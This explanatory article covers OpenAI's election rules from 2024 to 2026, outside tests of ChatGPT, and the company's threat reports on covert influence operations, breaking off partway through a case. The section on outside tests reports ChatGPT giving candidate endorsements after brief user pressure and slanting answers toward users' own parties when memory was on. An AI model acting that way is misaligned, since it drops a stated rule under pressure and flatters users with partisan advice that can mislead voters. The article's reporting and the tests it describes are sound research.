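# OpenAI's election policies and its reports on covert influence operations

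## What are OpenAI's election rules, and how have they changed since January 2024?

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has published rules for the use of its products around elections since January 2024. In February 2024 it also began publishing threat reports, which describe accounts it banned for abuse, and in May it began to report on accounts that belonged to covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines these operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who hide who they are or what they intend. A party that prints a misleading leaflet under its own name is not running a covert influence operation, but it would be if it published the same text under the name of an invented journalist.

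In 2024, over 50 countries held high-stakes elections, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils plans for tackling abuse ahead of 2024 elections*. It was the first major election cycle in which voters, governments and campaigns all had easy access to generative AI. Experts warned of a flood of deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) and of fabricated evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026).

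OpenAI's election safeguards apply to every user. ChatGPT may decline a request, for example, or send the user to an official website. These safeguards do little against operators who intend to break the rules and try to avoid notice. The company's investigators look for these operators, ban them and describe the cases in threat reports.

### The approach of January 2024

OpenAI (2024) set out its election rules on 15 January. Customers could not build applications for political campaigning or lobbying, or chatbots that pose as real people, such as candidates, or institutions, such as a local government. They also could not build anything that deters people from voting, whether by misstating when or where to vote or who is eligible, or by claiming that a vote is meaningless. DALL·E, the company's image generator, was set to decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates.

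OpenAI said it banned campaigning because it did not yet know how well its tools worked for personalised persuasion, meaning arguments tailored to the individual reader, and that it would keep the ban until it knew more. Researchers have since found part of the answer. In one of two studies that The Spokesman-Review reported in December 2025, a brief conversation with a chatbot was roughly four times as persuasive as television ads from recent US presidential elections. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to persuade, so the result is more relevant to what a campaign could build with ChatGPT, which the ban covered, than to ordinary use.

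That same January, OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, who was then challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. The case was easy because the bot was public and broke both the campaigning rule and the impersonation rule.

Under the plan, ChatGPT would also refer Americans to CanIVote.org, a voting-information site, for questions such as where to vote. This was arranged with the National Association of Secretaries of State. In May OpenAI added a similar referral for the European Parliament election. Images from DALL·E 3 would carry credentials, which are cryptographically signed data about an image's origin, under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). OpenAI was also experimenting with a classifier to recognise DALL·E images that lacked these credentials.

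### The figures of November 2024

On 8 November, three days after the US vote, OpenAI reported how the safeguards had performed:

- In the month before the election, roughly 1 million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org.
- On Election Day and the day after, around 2 million responses told people who asked about results to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters.
- In the month before Election Day, ChatGPT rejected an estimated 250,000-plus requests for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz.

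All of these figures count the times a safeguard worked. OpenAI did not publish how often the safeguards failed, which readers would also need to know to judge them. The number of refused image requests would be the same whether ChatGPT drew one of the five politicians 2,500 times that month, letting through about one request in a hundred, or 250,000 times, letting through half. That number also counts requests rather than people, and someone who is refused may well rephrase and try again. It doesn't separate people who wanted a joke from people who wanted to deceive. For the referrals, nobody outside the company can tell how many people followed the link or whether the rest of the answer was correct.

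### What changed by 2026

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) appeared in May, ahead of the US midterms, and the company updated it on 20 October.

| Subject | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning | No applications for campaigning or lobbying | No "scaled campaign messaging"; human-directed campaign work allowed |
| Political ads | Not mentioned | None on OpenAI's platform |
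| Images | Refusal to draw real people | Cartoon style for scenes of election interference, or scenes that may discourage voting |
| Provenance | C2PA credentials | C2PA credentials, SynthID watermarks and a public checking tool |
| How to vote | Referral to CanIVote.org | Democracy Works data inside ChatGPT, with official links |
| Results | Referral to news agencies and election boards | Live Associated Press vote counts in the US and Brazil |
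| Cyber defence | Not mentioned | Special model access for voting-system makers and state election authorities |

OpenAI has changed its campaigning rule mostly by defining what counts as campaigning. In June, Bernard (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that OpenAI's usage policies, the formal rules for all its customers, still banned any use for political campaigning, while its election statement seemed to allow much of it. OpenAI reconciles the two in a help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which defines "political campaigning" as the generation or distribution of scaled messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may therefore use ChatGPT to summarise polls, brainstorm slogans or help draft a speech that a person will deliver. It may not use ChatGPT to produce campaign emails, robocalls or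 social media comments, run a public chatbot, or work out which voter should get which message. Messages tailored to individuals or segments are banned even if a human reviews each one before it is sent.

This loosens the rules, but by less than it seems to. Targeting and tailoring, the activities closest to the original worry, remain banned. The newer restrictions also apply to every user, while the January 2024 statement referred to people who build applications. The stated reason has changed more than the rule. OpenAI no longer cites uncertainty about persuasion, and now says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. The narrower wording was in place by May 2026, but neither document gives a date or reason for the change.

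The rule on images is less clear. In November 2024 OpenAI presented the refusal to draw real people as a key guardrail, but its 2026 statement doesn't mention it. The October update instead has a rule about scenes. A request for a picture of someone stuffing a ballot box, for example, should now produce a cartoon. OpenAI says this reduces the risk that viewers mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while leaving room for satire and social commentary. The cartoon rule doesn't obviously cover a photorealistic picture of a candidate slumped drunk over a lectern, since that shows no election interference and need not discourage anyone from voting. The 2024 refusal would have covered it. OpenAI's general ban on election interference and on deception about where AI content came from may still apply, but that is a rule for users, so enforcing it depends on catching violations. OpenAI's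 election statement gives no date or reason for this change either.

The 2026 provenance measures are stronger. Google's SynthID technology puts an invisible watermark into the image, where it can survive a screenshot. C2PA data can hold more information but is easier to lose. The public tool, still a preview in May, checks for both. A positive result is informative, but a negative one is much less so, because the picture could be a real photograph, the work of another company's generator, or an OpenAI image whose marks somebody removed. The tool's FAQ acknowledges that marks can be removed, as Bernard noted.

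OpenAI used to send people elsewhere for voting information, but ChatGPT now answers them directly. It uses registration deadlines, polling places and other requirements that Democracy Works, a nonprofit, compiles with state and local officials. This is more convenient for voters, but it makes the accuracy of ChatGPT's own text matter more. The ban on political ads is new because OpenAI only began to carry advertising in some of its consumer products in 2026. The cyber-defence offer is also new. It let manufacturers registered with the US Election Assistance Commission, and later state election authorities, use OpenAI's models for free to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

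### Outside tests of ChatGPT's answers

AI companies drew widespread criticism in 2024 for inaccurate election answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections*. Some of it came from a January 2024 exercise at Columbia University, in which election officials and AI researchers put voters' questions to five language models, including ChatGPT-4. The models directed voters to nonexistent polling places and invented answers based on outdated information, Fortune (2024) reported. The testers used programming interfaces rather than the consumer chatbots, a limitation that Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* acknowledged. The exercise therefore could not show whether ChatGPT referred users to CanIVote.org, as OpenAI had promised it would.

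The 2026 tests are much larger. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presented a study of seven AI platforms for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for instance, missing a deadline. About one in ten of ChatGPT's voting answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in four for Microsoft's Copilot. One in ten is still a high rate for questions like "when is the deadline?", which the Democracy Works data should settle. But OpenAI did not announce that this data was live until 20 October, so some of the sampled answers may predate it.

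Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested a harder task for The Washington Post in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. They had six chatbots write more than 3,000 ballot guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, it cited a largely AI-written website and repeated the site's error of placing the county in the wrong congressional district. ChatGPT was among the chatbots that named a wrong district least often, but only because it usually didn't name one. Better data on voting procedure would not obviously have prevented these mistakes, which concerned who was on the ballot. OpenAI replied that it fixes problems when it learns of them and that ChatGPT displays its sources so people can assess them. After the Post contacted OpenAI, the company also appeared to change how ChatGPT handles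 such requests.

In November 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had worked to stop ChatGPT from recommending candidates, even to users who asked directly. Two tests from the last days before the 2026 midterms seem at first to have conflicting results on how well ChatGPT avoids doing so.

McQue (2026) reported the first for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR posed as three New York voters, one liberal, one conservative and one independent. ChatGPT and four other chatbots declined to recommend anyone when first asked. Within two or three prompts, often after NPR told the chatbot the user was "in a hurry", ChatGPT produced lists of candidates for the liberal and the conservative, but not for the independent. OpenAI objected that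 an experiment designed to elicit a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

The second test was closer to ordinary use. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each participant put the same questions to ChatGPT from their own account, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one of them OpenAI's, then rated the answers for partisan slant without being told which had drawn on memory. Of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, 2 contained an outright endorsement, both with memory on. Memory also tilted answers towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The shift is small and the analysis is preliminary, but OpenAI's counts of referrals and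 refusals don't measure this kind of slant.

The two results are compatible because ChatGPT almost always withholds an endorsement from someone who asks once but sometimes gives one under a little pressure. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that a rule against endorsements "has to work every time." Google's Gemini was the only chatbot in either test to meet that standard. It gave none of NPR's three voters an endorsement.

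### Outside tests of the image rules

Image generators did worse in tests. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran the Brennan Center's spring tests on six image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found that OpenAI's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. That result is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to draw real politicians, but it is what one would expect if the rule covers only scenes of election interference.

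The cartoon rule also does not seem to work reliably. A week after OpenAI announced it, *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete* (Pearl, 2026) included a ChatGPT image of someone destroying ballots. OpenAI had described the measure as a "layer of friction", but Pearl judged that it did not add much.

Provenance signals are supposed to help once such an image is loose, provided that people check it with the right tool. Asking a chatbot is a poor substitute. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reported that most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, including material they had generated themselves. (They did consistently push back against election conspiracy theories.)

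*OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reported on 28 October that OpenAI had set up an Election Operations Center for the 2026 midterms. According to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026), the center was to bring the company's teams together to respond quickly to misuse and stay active until officials had counted all the votes. In 2024, OpenAI added its figures to the top of its election statement within three days of the vote. The newest entry in the 2026 statement, dated 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, contains no counts of referrals, refusals or failures.

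## Who writes the threat reports, and how do they trace and rate an operation?

OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team traces the accounts behind covert influence operations. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded public discussion, the host described the team's members as analysts, investigators and security engineers who coordinate with the company's safety and legal teams.

Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator on the team, has studied influence operations for more than a decade. He was a journalist before he co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He later became the first head of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, and led threat intelligence at Meta. *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI's first report on the subject, covered five operations, including a Chinese network that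 Nimmo had discovered in 2019.

Michael Flossman, whom CyberScoop identified as a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote the October 2024 report with Nimmo. A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) listed six authors: Nimmo, Flossman, Kimo Bumanglag, Nathaniel Hartley, Jack Stubbs and Albert Zhang. The August 2026 report on a Russian campaign credits only OpenAI, so readers can't tell which investigators wrote it.

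OpenAI filed its October 2025, June 2026 and August 2026 reports under Global Affairs, the part of the company that deals with governments and public policy. It filed the February 2026 report under Security and the October 2026 report under Safety. A website heading doesn't establish whom the investigators answer to. The Global Affairs heading does fit the contents, though, because some of the introductions promote OpenAI's policy proposals to the US government, and readers need to separate that argument from the case evidence.

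OpenAI's first threat report, in February 2024, covered state-affiliated hackers, and its May report covered influence operations. From October 2024 to February 2026, the company mostly published collections that covered influence operations alongside scams and malware. By October 2025, it had reported on over 40 networks of all kinds. After February 2026, it turned to narrower reports, such as *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June (PRC stands for People's Republic of China) and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* in October.

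### From a lead to a published case

OpenAI's investigations often start with a lead from outside the company. Of the eleven cases in its October 2024 report, *Influence and cyber operations*, four came from internal detection, three from private tips about hackers, and four from public reporting by others. OpenAI did not estimate in the report how many networks neither it nor anyone else detects.

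The investigators then look for related accounts. Several accounts may use the same internet infrastructure, or somebody may have registered one with an email address already known from an attack. A single prompt (the instruction a user types) rarely reveals an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the full October report, describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive. The team therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across many requests.

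The investigators next examine the prompts and outputs, using ChatGPT to translate, sort and summarise them. This has cut some steps from days to minutes, although OpenAI says the work still requires human judgement throughout.

They also search the internet for the text that ChatGPT produced. OpenAI can contribute most at this step, because a match ties a private ChatGPT account to a public persona, and a social media company cannot see the ChatGPT side. A match can also show that an audience is fake. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) counted 220 comments that the operators had generated for one TikTok video, while the video displayed 199. The operators probably wrote most of the apparent public reaction themselves. Matching only works for material that others can see, so when another network generated what looked like direct messages, OpenAI could not confirm that anyone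 had sent them.

OpenAI then bans the accounts and shares what it knows, including technical indicators such as domain names, with other companies and sometimes with authorities. Sharing can reveal things that OpenAI could not have found alone. According to Jessica Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, after OpenAI passed on information about the Russian campaign of August 2026, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also reported that the operators had tried to plant fabricated papers by fictitious authors on academic research sites.

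Once OpenAI bans an operation, it can no longer observe it, and the operation may continue. In the 2025 discussion, Nimmo described a network whose social media accounts fell silent for about ten weeks after OpenAI banned it in 2024, then resumed with text that OpenAI's models had not written. Months later, Anthropic reported banning the same operation. Nimmo said of where the operators went next, "we don't have eyes on that". Operators can also run a downloadable model on their own computers, where no AI company sees the prompts. OpenAI noted in June 2026 that one Chinese influence effort favours this approach.

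In the last step, OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. It called those in its October 2024 report a "sample". A country's share of the published cases therefore doesn't measure its share of all influence operations, or even of those on ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that four of the ten cases in its June 2025 report likely originated in China, but several of the ten weren't influence operations. The reports are more useful as leads. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argued that AI companies should publish them routinely, as social media companies learned to do over the past decade, because they give researchers and journalists a starting point and help other companies act.

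### What OpenAI is in a position to see

From October 2024 through 2025, a typical case study had sections on the actor, the behavior and the completions (the model's outputs), and usually one on impact. OpenAI adapted the first three from an existing framework of actor, behavior and content. The narrower reports of 2026 still cover actor and impact but arrange the rest to suit the case. In both formats, the evidence is strongest for the completions because OpenAI has the text. OpenAI has to infer who the actor is, and it judges impact largely from what other companies' platforms display.

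In October 2024 OpenAI argued that AI companies see a middle stage of an operation. By the time operators come to ChatGPT, they already have internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, but they haven't yet published the finished posts. Email providers see an earlier stage, and social media platforms see a later one. This is a fair description of cases in which ChatGPT writes the posts.

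It fits the later cases less well. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators in the October 2026 report mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to create campaign content. These internal reports can reveal far more about an operation than a batch of tweets would, but they are the operators' own accounts, and people tend to exaggerate their work to their bosses.

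The team treats operators' descriptions of their own work with some care. One network in the June 2025 report used ChatGPT to draft a performance review that set out how it had built the operation. OpenAI compared the review with the network's behaviour on social media and found a close match. This is decent evidence of what the operators did, but a claim to have changed public opinion would be much harder to check this way.

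### How OpenAI attributes an operation

OpenAI usually attributes an operation to a country, with a hedge such as "likely" or "very likely". For example, in its February 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, the company wrote that a set of accounts "likely originated in China", based on "behavioral patterns and other findings". The users wrote their prompts in Chinese and were active at times that matched business hours in mainland China.

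These clues are suggestive but would not be enough on their own. Many people outside China write Chinese, and Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines are in the same time zone as Beijing. The unspecified "other findings" may well be the strongest evidence, but outsiders cannot assess them.

OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, so operators there use VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country. Using a VPN reveals little about where someone is, since many ordinary users have one too. Language mistakes can help trace an operation. OpenAI noticed that an article on the website at the centre of the August 2026 case called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, and someone translating from German would be unlikely to use it.

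Documents that operators upload or ask ChatGPT to edit can help OpenAI identify them more specifically than by country. In June 2026 OpenAI concluded that one group likely worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company, which had provincial governments as clients. That doesn't show that a provincial government ordered these posts, let alone that Beijing did. For a second group, OpenAI pointed to vocabulary typical of people associated with China's public security system, but said it could not establish the users' exact institutional affiliation. The report's title calls both operations "PRC-linked", which someone who saw only the title could easily take to mean that the Chinese government was behind them.

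To show that a government ordered an operation, OpenAI would need something like a contract, a payment or an instruction from an official. A user's claim to work for a government isn't enough. The June 2025 report describes a user who told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI stated that it had no independent evidence for this. The government that posts favour may not be the one behind them, either. According to OpenAI, a network that repeatedly praised the government of Azerbaijan in 2024 originated in the United States, and the range of its other topics suggested a commercial operator.

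### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates most influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before he joined the company. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* credits him with it and gives his job at the time as director of investigations at Graphika. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published the scale in 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, defined the six categories as follows:

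| Category | How far the operation gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | It spreads within one community on one platform |
| 2 | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
| 3 | It spreads across several social media platforms and reaches several communities |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
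| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

The scale's main attraction is that researchers can use it to compare operations quickly, from public data, without having to find out whether anybody changed their mind, which is hard to measure. As a result, a rating reveals little about persuasion, and an operation in Category 4 may not have changed any votes. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that only a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened otherwise, can show influence, and that platform metrics are at most a step towards this.

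A low category can also mislead. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* describes the scale as suited to operations that try to go viral but limited for others. For instance, a forged letter meant for one minister might stay in Category 1 until the minister acted on it.

The rating also covers the whole operation, regardless of AI's role in it. The case with the widest reach in the October 2024 report was a hoax on X, a fake error message that seemed to expose a Russian troll who had run out of ChatGPT credits. OpenAI rated it at the upper end of Category 3, although ChatGPT had not written the message.

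Nimmo's team applies his scale to cases it found and selected itself. He presumably knows better than anyone how to use the scale, and having one team do the rating helps keep the scores comparable. But OpenAI is rating the harm done by people who used its own product. The criteria rest on public evidence, so outsiders could check the scores if they had a full list of the accounts and posts, but OpenAI often publishes only examples.

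The team sometimes explains how a rating could be wrong. It placed one network in the June 2025 report at the low end of Category 3, but OpenAI said it would lower the rating if most of the network's likes and views proved to be fake. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reported that the two operations of October 2026 received higher ratings, a 4 and a 5, and were the first that OpenAI considered high-impact.

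### An example: STORM-2035

In August 2024 Microsoft published a list of website domains that it attributed to an Iranian influence operation it called STORM-2035. OpenAI used the list to look for related activity on ChatGPT, and found and banned a set of accounts. It had announced this by 17 August, when Paganini (2024) reported it in *OpenAI dismantled an Iranian influence operation targeting the U.S. presidential election*.

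OpenAI said in its October report that the operators had used ChatGPT in two ways. They generated English articles, typically of 700 to 900 words, which appeared on five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative. They also generated short comments in English and Spanish, which OpenAI found on more than a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. The X accounts included supposed supporters of each main US presidential candidate, and the Instagram account posed as a supporter of Scottish independence. Among their political posts, the accounts also posted about beauty and fashion, perhaps to look real. OpenAI ran the pictures in some of these posts through its DALL·E 3 classifier, which indicated that its own tools had not made them.

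Microsoft had known about websites, and OpenAI could now connect them with social media accounts. It shared the information with other companies, and Meta publicly confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to an Iranian campaign that it had already taken down, aimed at users in Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected the two operations before. (OpenAI's report dates the earlier campaign to 2021 in one place and Meta's takedown to December 2022 in another. The Meta document that it cites in both places is from December 2021, so the later date looks like an error.)

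The attribution to Iran is unusually solid because Microsoft and Meta had each traced a different part of the operation there. The evidence of low engagement comes mostly from OpenAI itself. Most of the posts it found had few or no likes, shares or comments, and it saw no sign that people were sharing the articles on social media. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 2. The operators were more positive about their impact, and one asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones.

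STORM-2035 reappears in OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (February 2025), which describes five banned accounts that produced a small number of tweets and articles for outlets linked to that network and to another Iranian operation. OpenAI said one operator might have been working for both, but called the overlap "small and isolated".

OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (June 2025) describes the network's return on a larger scale. This time the users wrote prompts in Persian and usually asked for about a dozen tweets at once, in English or Spanish. The tweets appeared on X from accounts posing as residents of the US, the UK, Ireland and Venezuela. Many of the profile pictures showed young women with their faces hidden behind a phone or another object, and some of the pictures seem to have come from Pinterest. A typical tweet had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

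OpenAI put this activity in Category 1, lower than its 2024 rating, mainly because it found the comments only on X. OpenAI suggested that the operators were now trying harder to keep their different lines of work separate. If so, the lower rating may not mean the operation had shrunk. The websites and the Instagram work could have continued with another company's model, or without AI, and OpenAI would not have seen them.

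## What did the reports find about Russian, Chinese, Iranian and Israeli operations?

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, concluded that the company's models had helped operators write more text with fewer language errors but did not seem to have gained them a meaningfully larger audience. OpenAI has repeated versions of this conclusion ever since. It fits the early cases, which mostly involved fake accounts posting comments that hardly anyone read, but is harder to apply to several later ones, in which operators got articles into real news outlets or provoked responses from officials.

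### The five operations of May 2024

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company had disrupted two operations from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one run by an Israeli company. All five used OpenAI's models to write text, but they also posted old memes and human-written comments.

Bad Grammar was a previously unreported Russian network. Its operators used the models to debug code that posted automatically on Telegram, then to write replies to other people's posts in Russian and English. Sometimes two of the network's fake American personas took opposite sides under the same post. The operators also posted some of the models' refusal messages by mistake.

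Doppelganger, an established Russian campaign against Ukraine and its Western allies, used OpenAI's models to write comments in five languages and to translate and correct articles. On 9GAG, a meme-sharing site, its posts typically got 5 to 10 upvotes, mainly from the campaign's own accounts, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. On X, its posts got around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which OpenAI took as a sign of fake amplification.

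Spamouflage is the Chinese network that Nimmo discovered in 2019. Its operators used the models to study social media, to write posts and to debug code for a website that published personal information about critics of the Chinese government. In one thread on X, they generated both a post attacking the dissident Cai Xia and all the replies to it. The only recorded views of some of the network's posts seemed to come from OpenAI's investigators.

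The Iranian operation, the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), used OpenAI's models for articles in English and French, and for headlines and website tags. The tags on one published article included the model's reply to the operator. IUVM's accounts on three social networks had 10, 76 and 274 followers.

STOIC, a political campaign management firm in Israel, ran the fifth operation, which OpenAI called Zero Zeno. The firm used OpenAI's models to invent personas and to write articles and comments, mostly about the war in Gaza and relations between Jews and Muslims. Some of its fake accounts posted the comments and others replied to them. Its targets were in Canada, the United States and Israel, and later India. KQED reported that Meta banned STOIC and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

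OpenAI attributed Zero Zeno to the company STOIC, not to the Israeli state. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned a STOIC campaign aimed at Americans. The ministry denied this.

OpenAI put Bad Grammar in Category 1 of the Breakout Scale because it stayed on Telegram, and put the other four operations in Category 2. Nimmo explained their limited reach by saying that AI helps with volume and translation but doesn't get the material in front of people. Researchers had followed Spamouflage for years before it used ChatGPT and had rarely seen it reach real people then either, which gives some basis for comparison. There is no similar basis for judging how Bad Grammar would have done without AI.

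### The 2024 elections

In October 2024 OpenAI reported that four of the networks it had disrupted, including the Iranian operation STORM-2035, had produced at least some content about elections. All four were in Category 2. STOIC also started posting about India's election in May 2024, criticising the ruling party and praising the opposition, but OpenAI disrupted this work less than 24 hours after it began.

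In November OpenAI disrupted another network, which supported one candidate in Ghana's presidential election. It ran the website of a supposed youth organisation and used ChatGPT mainly to write comments on its own social media posts to make the posts look popular.

This is decent evidence that the networks OpenAI caught did not spread widely, but it says little about any that the company missed.

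### China: newspaper articles and harassment

Sponsored Discontent, which OpenAI reported in February 2025, was the first case to break the pattern. Its operators, who were probably in China, wrote English comments attacking Cai Xia, much as Spamouflage had. They also had ChatGPT translate Chinese-language articles into Spanish and expand them. The articles described inequality, drug use, homelessness and political violence in the United States, and blamed both main parties.

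News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the articles, often on the day ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI listed 19 headlines, six of them from the Peruvian newspaper La República. It was the first time the company had seen a Chinese influence operation place articles in mainstream Latin American media.

The operators probably paid to place at least some of these articles. One site labelled an article "patrocinado" (sponsored), and an operator asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. OpenAI put the operation in Category 4 because the sites have many readers, but it could not tell how many of them read these articles, and some, such as a sponsored article about American hotel strikes, may have had very few readers.

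The "cyber special operations" of February 2026 were much larger. OpenAI banned one ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who used it to polish status reports on campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The status reports mentioned 300 operators in the user's province alone and equivalent teams in other provinces. They also described thousands of accounts, activity on more than 300 foreign platforms and over 100 tactics.

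In mid-October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included negative comments about her, complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, and accusations that she had far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

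OpenAI then found one of the campaign's unusual hashtags, which translates as "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so the refusal seems to have denied the operators one tool without stopping them. No video that OpenAI found had more than four views, but the refusal does little to explain these poor results, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

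The wider programme didn't attract much of an audience either. In one update, the user counted over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments.

Audience size is the wrong measure for much of this work, though, because a campaign against a dissident can succeed if one person reads it and stops speaking out. The user described operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn one dissident, and others who spread a fake obituary and photos of a gravestone for the activist Jie Lijian. OpenAI gave the programme no Breakout rating.

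OpenAI could not check many of the user's claims, but some matched public evidence. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported the spread of false claims of Jie's death in 2023, and X had restricted the account of another target, Hui Bo. The user is the only source for the claims that the operation had hundreds of staff and used Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

China's smaller efforts continued alongside this. An operation that posted about technology and tariffs, which OpenAI reported in June 2026, reached only Category 1.

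### Russia: from content farms to false fronts

The February 2026 report also covered Fish Food, a set of accounts used to write material for Rybar. Rybar is a pro-Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Some of the material appeared under Rybar's name, and some on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to it.

One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship. Six tweets are a small sample, and because AI wrote all of them, they can't show whether human-written tweets would have done better or worse.

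The main Fish Food user also asked ChatGPT to work on proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals. It rated the operation at the top of Category 3.

OpenAI rated two operations in the same report slightly higher, at the low end of Category 4, although they attracted little attention on social media. No Bell, which probably originated in Russia, got pro-Russian articles onto African news sites. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen, but OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists. In the other operation, Trolling Stone, Russian-speaking users defended Konstantin Rudnev, the leader of an alleged cult, after his arrest in Argentina. Regional news outlets in Argentina seem to have published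 some of the operation's articles.

By then, Russian operators had also begun to build institutions. The campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts in Israel. The institute's website featured a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably, and it listed scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

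The operators used ChatGPT for social media posts that promoted the institute and for the logos of a dozen Telegram channels. They did not use it to write any of the site's articles or country reports. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category 3.

Outsiders confirmed much of the deception. Brandt reported that the site listed at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Fortune (2026) found that some scholars on the list had died before the institute was founded. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank. OpenAI noted that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but it could not say how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

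Dark Clark, which OpenAI reported in October 2026, was more elaborate. Its front was the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. The operators ran it through an invented leader, Mia Clark, and recruited real researchers in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These researchers wrote most of the center's material, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

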